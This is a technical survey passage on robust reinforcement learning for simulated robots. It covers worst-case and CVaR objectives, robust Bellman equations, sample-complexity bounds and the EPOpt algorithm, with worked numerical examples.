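# Robust reinforcement learning when the environment's parameters shift, and how to choose training conditions with little data

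## The problem, the objectives and the terms

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase the total of later rewards. Training on a physical machine takes too many attempts, some of which cause damage, so engineers often train the controller in a physics simulator and then move it to the machine. Masses, friction and motor strength usually differ between the two, so a controller that worked in simulation may fail on the machine. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train controllers that keep working despite such differences.

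The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, gives a small example of the failure. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained three policies (controllers, here neural networks) at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, then tested each across a range of masses. Even slightly different masses made the hopper fall over when it tried to move forward, and none of the policies coped with the whole range. In a wider test, they trained a policy at one central choice of mass, friction and joint properties and ran it on a grid of other choices. Its median score was 1,323, whereas hopping to the end of a run without falling scores roughly 2,500. On the best quarter of the grid, it scored above 3,000. The policy had learned to hop very well, but only for bodies close to the one it had trained on.

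Ten years later, the problem is still open. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones under 220 altered conditions, including changed physics, noisy sensors and delayed actions. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. The robust group scored higher on average, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where fixed reference scores mark 0 and 100.

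### A family of decision processes

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition rule $T$ that sets the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to end is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ that makes later rewards count for less.

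To describe a robot whose mass is uncertain we need a whole family of these processes, indexed by a parameter vector $p$:

$$\mathcal{M}(p) = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T_p, R_p, \gamma, \rho_p).$$

One value of $p$, such as torso mass 6 and friction 2, is a parameter setting. It fixes one version of the environment. States and actions are the same throughout the family, while the physics changes with $p$. The expected return of a policy in one setting is

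$$\eta(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; p\right],$$

where $T$ without a subscript is the length of the trajectory and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The source distribution $P$ is the probability distribution from which training settings come. The target is the environment where the policy will finally run, and nobody knows its parameters exactly.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls such a family a contextual decision process. By its definition, the setting can change between trajectories but not within one, and the policy may or may not observe it. In the hopper experiments, the policy observes joint positions and velocities but not the mass. A policy with memory could still infer something about the mass from how the body responds to its actions.

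Two simulated robots recur in this literature, both in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper is a planar body with four parts and three powered joints, described by 12 state variables. Its reward at each step is forward velocity, minus a small penalty on the size of the joint torques, plus a bonus of 1 for staying up, and the trajectory ends early if the torso drops too low or tips too far. Half-Cheetah is a planar two-legged runner with 18 state variables and six powered joints, and a reward of the same form with a heavier torque penalty. Rajeswaran and colleagues gave each parameter a normal distribution, cut off at fixed limits:

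| Parameter | Hopper: mean (s.d.), limits | Half-Cheetah: mean (s.d.), limits |
|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6.0 (1.5), 3.0 to 9.0 | 6.0 (1.5), 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Ground friction | 2.0 (0.25), 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 (0.1), 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Joint damping | 2.5 (1.0), 1.0 to 4.0 | 1.5 (0.5), 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Joint inertia (armature) | 1.0 (0.25), 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.125 (0.04), 0.05 to 0.2 |

*An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran, 2019) reuses these distributions but gives the standard deviation of Hopper's damping as 2.0. Its experiments vary only mass and friction, so the discrepancy does not affect its comparison with the earlier results.

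### Three objectives

What should a robust policy maximise? The simplest answer is the mean return over the source distribution:

$$J_{\text{mean}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\left[\eta(\pi, p)\right].$$

Training for the mean needs only uniform sampling, which here means drawing settings from $P$ without regard to difficulty. (Several papers call this ERM, for empirical risk minimisation.) But as Narayanaswami and colleagues point out, the mean can be close to its maximum even when performance drops sharply in some region of the parameter space.

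Robust control traditionally goes to the opposite extreme and scores a policy by its worst setting in some permitted set $U$:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{p \in U} \eta(\pi, p).$$

This objective uses no probabilities, so a setting in $U$ that will almost never occur counts as much as the most likely one.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the two. Pick a fraction $\varepsilon$, find the return $q_\varepsilon$ that separates the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of settings from the rest, and average over that worst fraction:

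$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\left[\eta(\pi, p) \;\middle|\; \eta(\pi, p) \le q_\varepsilon(\pi)\right].$$

(With only a few discrete settings, several may tie at $q_\varepsilon$, and we then count only enough of them to bring the total probability to exactly $\varepsilon$.) At $\varepsilon = 1$ this is the mean, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

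An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Policy A has a return of 3,600 in nine of ten equally likely settings and 400 in the tenth. Policy B has a return of 3,100 in all ten.

- On the mean, A wins: $(9 \times 3{,}600 + 400)/10 = 3{,}280$, against 3,100 for B.
- On CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, B wins. The worst tenth is a single setting, so the scores are 400 for A and 3,100 for B.
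- In between, A's CVaR is $3{,}600 - 320/\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.1, which puts the crossover at $\varepsilon = 0.64$.

With these numbers, B scores higher under both the worst-case objective and CVaR at 0.1. If the bad setting instead has a probability of only 1 in 100, the worst-case scores stay the same, and B still wins by 3,100 to 400. But the worst tenth for A now consists mostly of settings where it does well, so its CVaR at 0.1 rises to 3,280 and A wins on that measure. The right choice depends on how bad a failure would be and on how far one trusts the probabilities in $P$, which are usually guesses.

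CVaR can also be read as a measure of robustness to errors in the simulator. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR equals the ordinary mean under the most damaging reweighting of the probabilities that a fixed budget allows. Applied to settings, the budget lets an imaginary opponent multiply any setting's probability by at most $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the opponent can multiply by ten, which in the original example is just enough to put all the weight on A's bad setting. A high CVaR therefore guarantees a high mean even if $P$ understates the probabilities of some settings by up to that factor. The guarantee does not cover settings to which $P$ gives zero probability.

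Papers also differ in what they rank. The formula above ranks settings by their expected return, and *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) does the same, using a learned value function to estimate the return in each setting. The EPOpt algorithm runs one trajectory per sampled setting, ranks the trajectories, and updates the policy on the worst tenth. A trajectory from an easy setting can therefore land in the worst tenth because of an unlucky start.

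Papers use two opposite conventions for the subscript in CVaR. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) defines $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ as the mean over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so a small $\alpha$ means a strict test. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also counts from the low end of the returns. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) works with losses and defines $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ as the mean over the worst $1 - \alpha$, so its $\text{CVaR}_{0.9}$ covers the worst tenth. A reader who took that for the worst nine tenths would score policy A at about 3,244 in the first example and wrongly choose it over B. From here on, $\varepsilon$ means the worst fraction, so a subscript of 0.9 in the second convention becomes $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

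### Where the target may lie

All three objectives cover only the settings that someone thought to include. The target may be one of these settings, lie outside the trained range, or differ in a way that no varied parameter represents.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call performance within the trained range interpolation and performance beyond it extrapolation. They use a version of Hopper from a different software package and vary its motor power, torso density and joint friction. Density is 1,000 by default, 750 to 1,250 in the ordinary range, and 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the extreme one. They counted a run as a success if the robot walked 20 metres. With PPO, a common training algorithm, the success rate was 85.5% when training and testing both used the default setting, 39.7% when both used the ordinary range, and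 10.4% for extrapolation. The extrapolation figure is a geometric mean of three pairings of training and testing conditions. In two of them the policy had trained only at the default setting, so the figure doesn't only measure how policies trained on a range perform outside it.

The drop is not always that steep. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid policy trained with domain randomisation (training one policy across many randomly drawn simulator settings) succeeded in 94.1% of simulated tests inside the trained range and 89.5% outside it. The two studies use different robots, ranges and definitions of success, so the contrast mainly shows that the difficulty of tests "outside the range" varies.

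Unmodelled effects are a different kind of gap. The same humanoid study added an elastic spring to every joint in the test simulator, creating a compliance that no choice of rigid-body masses or frictions can reproduce. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) tests changes to known physical parameters separately from added springs, whose torques depend on the history of the motion and couple the joints to one another. Widening the range of $p$ does not make it include a target with such effects, though it may still help by making the policy more tolerant in general.

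Some papers use the term more loosely. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested unmodelled effects by fixing torso mass at 6 during training while varying friction, damping and inertia, then changing the mass at test time. Their policy worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. This is encouraging, but the simulator could have varied mass during training, so it is an easier test than adding a spring that the simulator has no parameter for.

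### What a trajectory costs

This report measures data use in trajectories. Their source matters a great deal. A simulated trajectory uses computing time, and many can run in parallel. A real trial, meaning a trajectory on the target, requires a machine and a supervisor and carries some risk of breakage.

The hopper experiments show how far apart the two budgets can be. Each training iteration simulated one trajectory of up to 1,000 steps in each of 240 settings, and the main robustness results took 150 to 200 iterations, or 36,000 to 48,000 simulated trajectories. In a separate experiment, where the target lay far from the bulk of the source distribution, Rajeswaran and colleagues used data from the target to correct that distribution. After 5 target trajectories they had a policy that roughly stayed upright for the whole run, and after 11 they had a good one. They estimated that training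 from scratch on the target would take more than 20,000 trajectories. However, the target was also a simulated hopper, so the 5 and 11 trajectories stand in for real trials and were not confirmed on a physical robot.

"Sample efficiency" can refer to either budget, and a method that uses less of one may use more of the other. Most methods that choose training settings aim to save simulated data, where the waste is easy to see. To train on the hard settings by keeping only the worst tenth of 240 trajectories, a method has to simulate all 240 and discard 216, nine times as many as it keeps.

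### The tools for training and for choosing

Nearly all the deep-learning methods in this field improve the policy by policy gradient. The algorithm runs the current policy, records a batch of trajectories, and changes the network's weights $\theta$ so that trajectories with high returns become more probable. The direction of the change is an average over the batch of

$$\left(R(\tau) - b\right)\, \nabla_\theta \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(\tau),$$

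where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ and $b$ is a baseline, so that better-than-baseline trajectories gain probability and the others lose it. TRPO and PPO, the usual algorithms here, add a limit on how far one update can move the policy. For the mean return any constant will do as a baseline. For CVaR it will not: Tamar and colleagues proved that the baseline has to be the cut-off return $q_\varepsilon$, and they give a case where leaving it out makes the error in the gradient arbitrarily large. Their estimate also rests on only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, which makes it noisy when $\varepsilon$ is small.

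Choosing which settings to simulate is a separate problem, and much of the work on it uses ideas from bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms", after slot machines) whose average payoffs are unknown. Each pull gives one noisy payoff, and the player must divide pulls between options that look good and options that remain uncertain. In robust training, the arms are parameter settings, a pull is one simulated trajectory, and the payoff is the negative of the return, so a player who maximises payoff finds the settings where the policy does worst. In a linear bandit, the average payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the arm, so a trajectory at mass 4 also helps estimate the payoff at mass 5.

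Upper-confidence sampling picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted payoff plus some multiple of its uncertainty. When the aim is to find the setting with the lowest return, the rule subtracts the uncertainty instead. Suppose the predicted return is 1,000 give or take 100 at one setting and 1,500 give or take 800 at another. Subtracting one margin of error gives 900 and 700, so the rule simulates the second setting, even though its predicted return is higher. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores by drawing one set of payoffs at random from those the data leave plausible, in proportion to their probability, and pulling the arm that would be best if that draw were true.

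Bayesian optimisation applies similar reasoning to any function that can be evaluated only a few times. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an error bar at every point, including points not yet tried. An acquisition rule, which may be the upper-confidence rule, uses these to choose the next point to evaluate, and the model is then updated with the result. Here the function would map a parameter setting to the policy's return.

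In robust training, each update changes the policy and therefore the function being searched, a complication that textbook versions of these methods leave out. Older trajectories then describe a policy that no longer exists. Wang and colleagues, who predict difficulty from past results, argue that a small update will probably preserve the ranking of settings by difficulty even when the returns change. Whether this holds affects how long past trajectories stay useful and how many new ones a sampler must collect.

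## Robust Markov decision processes and what robustness costs in data (2005–2026)

The oldest line of work treats robustness as a planning problem. Given a model of the environment and a description of how wrong it may be, the planner computes the policy with the best worst-case performance. Satia and Lave studied this problem in 1973, and two papers gave it its modern form: Iyengar (2002), *Robust dynamic programming*, published in a journal in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both papers are motivated by the fact that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which engineers estimate from limited data.

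### The robust Bellman equation

Ordinary planning computes a value $V(s)$ for each state, which is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards under the best policy. The Bellman equation obtains it from the values of the possible next states. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single next-state distribution $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of distributions. The planner picks an action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst member of the set:

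$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} u(s')\,V(s') \right].$$

A backup is one computation of the right-hand side for one state. Suppose a robot has two states, upright and fallen, with current values of 100 and 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

- Running pays 10 and keeps the robot upright with estimated probability 0.9. The ordinary backup gives $10 + 0.9 \times 90 = 91$.
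- Walking pays 5 and keeps it upright with estimated probability 0.95, which gives $5 + 0.9 \times 95 = 90.5$.

The ordinary planner therefore runs. Suppose the engineer has less data on running than on walking, and so lets the opponent shift 0.2 of the probability for running but 0.05 for walking. (The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other.) Running now keeps the robot upright with probability 0.7 and is worth $10 + 0.9 \times 70 = 73$. Walking is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 90 = 86$, so the robust planner walks.

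With thousands of states the inner minimum looks like a search over thousands of probabilities. A dual formula, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use for total variation sets of radius $\sigma$, reduces it to a search for one number $\alpha$ between the lowest and highest values:

$$\min_{u} \sum_{s'} u(s')V(s') = \max_{\alpha} \left\{ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \min\left(V(s'), \alpha\right) - \sigma\left(\alpha - \min_{s'} V(s')\right) \right\}.$$

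For running, the expression in braces is $0.9\alpha - 0.2\alpha$. It is largest at $\alpha = 100$ and gives 70, as before.

Iyengar proved that repeated backups converge, because each round multiplies the largest error in the table of values by at most $\gamma$. His sets contain every distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the estimate. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, using the logarithm of their probability ratios. For a chosen confidence level, he made the permitted divergence inversely proportional to the number of times the state and action appear in the data.

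Robust planning takes more computing time than ordinary planning, but reports differ on how much more. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's timings on random problems with 500 states, robust value iteration needed about as many iterations as ordinary value iteration but took just under twice as long. At 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds compared with 136, using his unoptimised code. In a separate set of stopping problems, robust policies at 95% confidence had about 15% less value than the ordinary policy on the estimated model, but their worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. He called these results preliminary.

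### Rectangularity and the fixed unknown mass

The robust Bellman equation treats each state-action pair separately, so it requires that the opponent's choice at one pair not limit its choices at other pairs or at later times. Iyengar called this assumption rectangularity, a name taken from economics. Under it, the full uncertainty set is the product of the sets for each state-action pair, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

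A rectangular opponent can change the robot's mass from one state to the next, even when the real mass is unknown but fixed. Suppose a robot with a mass of either 4 or 8 must jump a gap and then cross a windy bridge. The light robot clears the gap with probability 0.9 and crosses the bridge with probability 0.6. For the heavy robot, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9. At either mass, the robot finishes with probability 0.54. The rectangular opponent makes the robot heavy at the gap and light on the bridge, which lowers the probability to $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. If finishing gives a reward of 100 and a safe detour gives 45, the robust planner takes the detour because its worst-case expected reward for the direct route is 36. The direct route's true expected reward is 54 at either mass.

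Iyengar made the same point with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and first reveals only whether it is green, then reveals its colour. The probabilities at both steps depend on the same unknown share of blue balls, but rectangularity lets the opponent use one share at the first step and another at the second. If blue balls can make up anywhere from none to two thirds of the urn, the calculated probability of red can range from one ninth to 1, even though exactly a third of the balls are red.

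He showed that if a policy uses the same rule on every visit to a state, its worst-case value does not depend on whether the opponent can change the transition probabilities between visits. This result covers changes over time, but its opponent still chooses separately for each state and action, so it does not help with the gap and the bridge, where each state occurs only once. Rectangularity also removes any benefit from learning about the mass. A policy with memory could infer from the jump that the robot is heavy, but a rectangular opponent can still make it light on the bridge.

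Without rectangularity, the worst-case parameters in one state can depend on those in another, so the planner can no longer solve one state at a time. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly on all large problems. The best policy may also need to be randomized and depend on the whole history. Mannor, Mebel and Xu, in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, looked for a middle ground between separate sets for each state, which make policies conservative, and fully coupled sets, which are intractable. Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular, and propose a policy gradient method in place of dynamic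 programming.

These hardness results concern general uncertainty sets. When the uncertainty is limited to a short list of mass and friction settings, one can estimate a fixed policy's worst case by running it in every setting and taking the lowest average return. The difficulty is then collecting enough trajectories, because the number of settings grows quickly with the number of parameters.

### CVaR as a limited reweighting

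The opponent behind CVaR, introduced earlier, can only reweight the settings in $P$. If it multiplies the probability of setting $p$ by a weight $w(p)$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi) = \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\left[w(p)\,\eta(\pi,p)\right], \qquad 0 \le w(p) \le \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}, \quad \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\left[w(p)\right] = 1.$$

The proof is short. Write $q$ for the cut-off return $q_\varepsilon(\pi)$ and $\eta$ for $\eta(\pi,p)$. Because the weights average 1,

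$$\mathbb{E}[w\eta] = q + \mathbb{E}\left[w(\eta - q)\right] \ge q + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min(\eta - q,\, 0)\right].$$

The inequality holds because settings above the cut-off contribute at least zero, and settings below it contribute least when given the largest allowed weight. The opponent reaches this bound by putting weight $1/\varepsilon$ on the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of settings and zero on the rest. The reweighted mean is then the mean over that worst fraction, which is CVaR by definition.

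Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the opponent can make any setting at most ten times as likely as it is under $P$. Suppose also that a policy returns 400 in a region of very heavy robots, which has probability 0.03 under $P$, and 3,600 everywhere else. The opponent raises the region's probability to 0.3, so the CVaR is $0.3 \times 400 + 0.7 \times 3{,}600 = 2{,}640$. A company with a fleet of robots can rely on an average return of at least 2,640 if no setting is more than ten times as common in its fleet as under $P$. The owner of one very heavy robot still gets 400. The bound doesn't cover a single robot when $P$ is continuous, because one exact mass puts all the probability on a point, and no finite multiple of $P$'s density can do that. CVaR therefore protects only averages over a population of targets, and only for settings that $P$ includes.

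This opponent does not change a setting along the route, so a robot that is heavy at the gap stays heavy on the bridge. If both masses are equally likely, the CVaR of the direct route is 54 for every $\varepsilon$, and the planner does not take the detour.

The same formula applies to ranking trajectories instead of settings. The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, so an opponent who doubles the probability of three transitions has used a factor of eight, out of a limit of ten. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), by Chow and colleagues, builds on this connection and uses CVaR to handle risk and robustness together in Markov decision processes. Because the limit applies to the whole trajectory, choosing the action with the best CVaR afresh at every step can fail. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR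 Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this rule doesn't find an optimal policy for either the CVaR of the whole return or the version that applies CVaR step by step.

The dual form also accounts for the shape of the gradient that Tamar and colleagues derived. Only the worst trajectories have a non-zero weight, so only they appear in the estimate from $N$ trajectories:

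$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon N} \sum_{i:\, R(\tau_i) \le \hat{q}} \left(R(\tau_i) - \hat{q}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the cut-off return in the batch. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) tries to speed up the estimation of CVaR with importance sampling, which draws rare bad outcomes more often and corrects for it with weights. Worst-subset training applies a similar estimate to neural networks.

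### The price when the simulator can start anywhere

Robust planning needs the centre of each uncertainty set, which is usually given by the simulator's transition probabilities. The simulator only produces samples, so a learner has to estimate these probabilities. Most theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state and action as often as the learner likes. Bounds in this setting count single transitions because there are no trajectories.

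Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $\Delta$ the permitted error in the value of the learned policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary learning needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$ samples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) gave early upper bounds on the number of samples needed for robust learning, and Shi and colleagues improved them. Chi-squared divergence, in the second row, is the average squared relative change in the probabilities.

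| Uncertainty set, radius $\sigma$ | Panaganti and Kalathil | Shi and colleagues | Compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^4\Delta^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\Delta^2}$ | The same for small $\sigma$, then less |
| Chi-squared | $\frac{S^2A(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\Delta^2}$ | $\frac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\Delta^2}$ | More when $\sigma$ is near 1 or extremely large |

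The earlier bounds all exceeded the number of samples that ordinary, non-robust learning needs, and nobody knew whether robust learning required the extra samples. Shi and colleagues also proved lower bounds on the number of samples any algorithm needs. For total variation, these match their upper bound across almost the whole range of $\sigma$. For chi-squared sets, they match when $\sigma$ is near 1, and elsewhere the gap depends on the discount factor.

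So robust learning can need less data than ordinary learning. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a total variation radius of 0.2, it needs 20 times fewer samples to reach the same absolute error. This is because an opponent who can always send the robot to the worst state with probability 0.2 leaves little difference between good and bad states. Ordinary values can differ by up to 100 at this discount factor, whereas robust values differ by at most about 5, which makes the estimates less noisy. However, an absolute error of 1 is 1% of the ordinary range and about 20% of the robust one. If we instead require an error of 1% of the range in both cases, the formulas imply that robust learning needs about 20 times more data.

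For a chi-squared set with $\sigma = 1$ and the same discount factor, robust learning needs about 100 times more data at equal absolute error. Rare events cause part of the difficulty. Suppose the robot's estimated probability of falling in the simulator is 0.01, but the true probability is 0.02. The opponent can raise the estimate to about 0.11 and the true probability to about 0.16, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of about 0.05 in the worst case. Under total variation, the error stays at 0.01 because the opponent adds a fixed amount.

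### Learning from trajectories alone

A learner without a generative model cannot sample from arbitrary states, just as a physical robot cannot start in mid-fall. It has to run whole trajectories from the start and observes only the states it reaches. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Its algorithm estimates transition probabilities from counts of observed transitions and runs robust backups on those estimates, adding a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. It then runs the resulting policy for one trajectory and repeats the process.

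The obstacle is that a state may be rare in the simulator but common in the worst case. He et al. measure this with a visitation ratio $C$. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the worst-case transitions by the probability under the simulator's transitions. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If a robot slips in 1 out of 1,000 simulated trajectories but in 1 out of 5 worst-case trajectories, $C$ is at least 200.

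Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, give bounds without this ratio. The table states both groups' results as numbers of trajectories of $H$ steps, with $m$ for the smallest positive transition probability. (Ghosh and colleagues need to count only the transitions that the best robust policy encounters.)

| Uncertainty set | He and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
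|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $C S^3 A H^4/\Delta^2$ | none |
| Chi-squared | $(1+\sqrt{\sigma})^2\, C S^3 A H^4/\Delta^2$ | $(1+\sigma)\, S A H^4/\Delta^2$ |
| KL | $\left(1 + \frac{H\sqrt{S}}{\sigma m}\right)^2 C S A H^2/\Delta^2$ | $e^{2H^2} S A H^4/(m\Delta^2)$ |

Every entry is higher than the roughly $SAH^3/\Delta^2$ that ordinary learning from trajectories needs. Some of the excess may come from the proofs, because the lower bounds of He and colleagues confirm the dependence on $C$ but not the extra factors of $S$ and $H$. The last KL bound is useless in practice because its exponential already exceeds $10^{86}$ at $H = 10$.

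The two groups disagree on a basic point. Ghosh and colleagues write that chi-squared and KL sets "are not affected by rarely visited states", but He and colleagues construct problems for all three kinds of set in which both $C$ and the amount of data needed to learn are exponentially large.

A small example supports He and colleagues. A robot slides over a row of 20 ice patches. On each patch, the simulator gives it an equal chance of reaching safe ground or sliding on. Beyond the last patch is a cliff edge, where only one of two actions saves it. A chi-squared set of radius 1 lets the opponent make sliding on certain at every patch, so in the worst case a robot that has not learned the right action always reaches the edge. In the simulator, however, the robot reaches the edge only about once in a million trajectories, and each further patch doubles the number the learner needs to see it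 once. For long enough chains, this number exceeds any bound that grows only as a power of $H$. The chi-squared bound of Ghosh and colleagues therefore seems to need a condition that rules such chains out.

Earlier work on total variation sets avoided the problem by assuming fail states, which give no reward and cannot be left. The opponent then pushes the robot towards these states, where there is nothing left to learn. Hopper nearly fits this assumption because the trajectory ends when the robot falls, but a task where the robot has to recover from a fall does not fit it.

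The experiments that accompany these bounds use tiny problems. He and colleagues used one with six states and three steps, where the learned policy got worse as they raised $C$. In another, with five states, all their robust policies beat the ordinary one once the perturbation of the test environment exceeded 0.6. On Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes in the ice, the robust policies did better in most cases.

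### From tables to neural policies

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them impossible to apply directly to a robot. Dividing each of Hopper's 12 state variables into ten intervals gives $10^{12}$ states before counting actions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) keeps the goal of learning from trajectories but replaces the table with general function approximators. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns Q-learning, which updates the values of actions directly. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces discounted reward with the long-run average.

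Two other assumptions limit how far the tabular theorems apply to training a neural policy. The theorems assume that the algorithm solves the estimated problem almost exactly, but policy gradient on a neural network may stop at a poor policy however much data it has. They also assume rectangular uncertainty sets, which let the transition probabilities vary independently from state to state, whereas a fixed unknown mass has the same value in every state.

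Unlike the learner in these theorems, which gathers all its data from one nominal environment, a practitioner with an adjustable simulator can run any parameter setting. If $P$ produces a very heavy robot once in a thousand draws, an engineer can still simulate a hundred of them in a row. Most of the trajectories then go into finding out which settings need this extra simulation, and none of the bounds above includes those trajectories.

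## Training on the worst tenth of simulated settings (2016–2022)

EPOpt, the algorithm behind the hopper results described earlier, simulates a large batch of random settings and trains only on the worst runs. Later methods replaced the random batch with a learned opponent, and then with a direct search over the physical parameters.

### One iteration of EPOpt

Each iteration starts from the current policy and the source distribution $P$, and has five steps:

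1. Draw $N$ parameter settings from $P$.
2. Run the policy once in each setting and record the return $R(\tau_k)$ of each trajectory.
3. Find the cut-off return $\hat{q}$ that separates the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch from the rest.
4. Keep only the trajectories with returns at or below $\hat{q}$.
5. Update the policy on these trajectories with one step of an ordinary policy gradient algorithm.

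Rajeswaran and colleagues set $N = 240$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so each update used 24 trajectories. They chose TRPO for the last step. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method without a limit on step size, did significantly worse in their comparison.

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small $\varepsilon$ from the beginning made learning unstable, so they ran 100 iterations at $\varepsilon = 1$ and then 100 at the value they wanted. An untrained hopper falls in almost every run, and the algorithm learns what to reinforce from the few runs that go well. Keeping only the worst tenth ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) throws those runs away.

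The update also needs a baseline, as an example with three kept trajectories shows. Their returns are 400, 800 and 1,000, and 1,000 is the cut-off.

- Without a baseline, the weights in the gradient are 400, 800 and 1,000. All are positive, so the update makes all three runs more probable, although they are among the worst in the batch.
- With the cut-off as baseline, which Tamar and colleagues proved correct for CVaR, the weights are −600, −200 and 0.
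- EPOpt fits its baseline to the kept trajectories. If we simplify this baseline to a single number, the mean of 733, the weights are about −333, 67 and 267.

EPOpt's update therefore only approximates the CVaR gradient. With the simplified baseline, it raises the average of the returns below a fixed cut-off, but it does not reward the policy for lifting a run past the cut-off. The approximation worked well in practice, but when Rajeswaran and colleagues removed the baseline at the switch to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average return dropped very quickly.

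In 2026, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* still described CVaR policy gradients as sample-inefficient and proposed a remedy based on gradients of the quantile.

### Bad luck and hard settings

An unlucky run in an easy setting can end up in EPOpt's worst tenth. Suppose nine tenths of settings are easy and the hopper falls in 10% of runs there, while in the other tenth it falls in half of them. A batch of 240 runs then contains about 22 falls from easy settings and 12 from hard ones. If all falls score equally badly, the 24 trajectories kept are a random selection from these 34, and nearly two thirds of them come from easy settings. Hard settings then supply about 36% of the training data, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. Ranking by expected return would select all 24 from hard settings. Using ten runs per setting would make the ranking much more accurate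 but require ten times as many runs.

How much this matters depends on how noisy the returns are. The finished hopper policy's returns had little noise, since in each setting their 10th percentile over different starting conditions nearly equaled the expected return. Early in training, when the policy still falls often and acts more randomly, the ranking is probably less reliable.

### What robustness cost on the hopper

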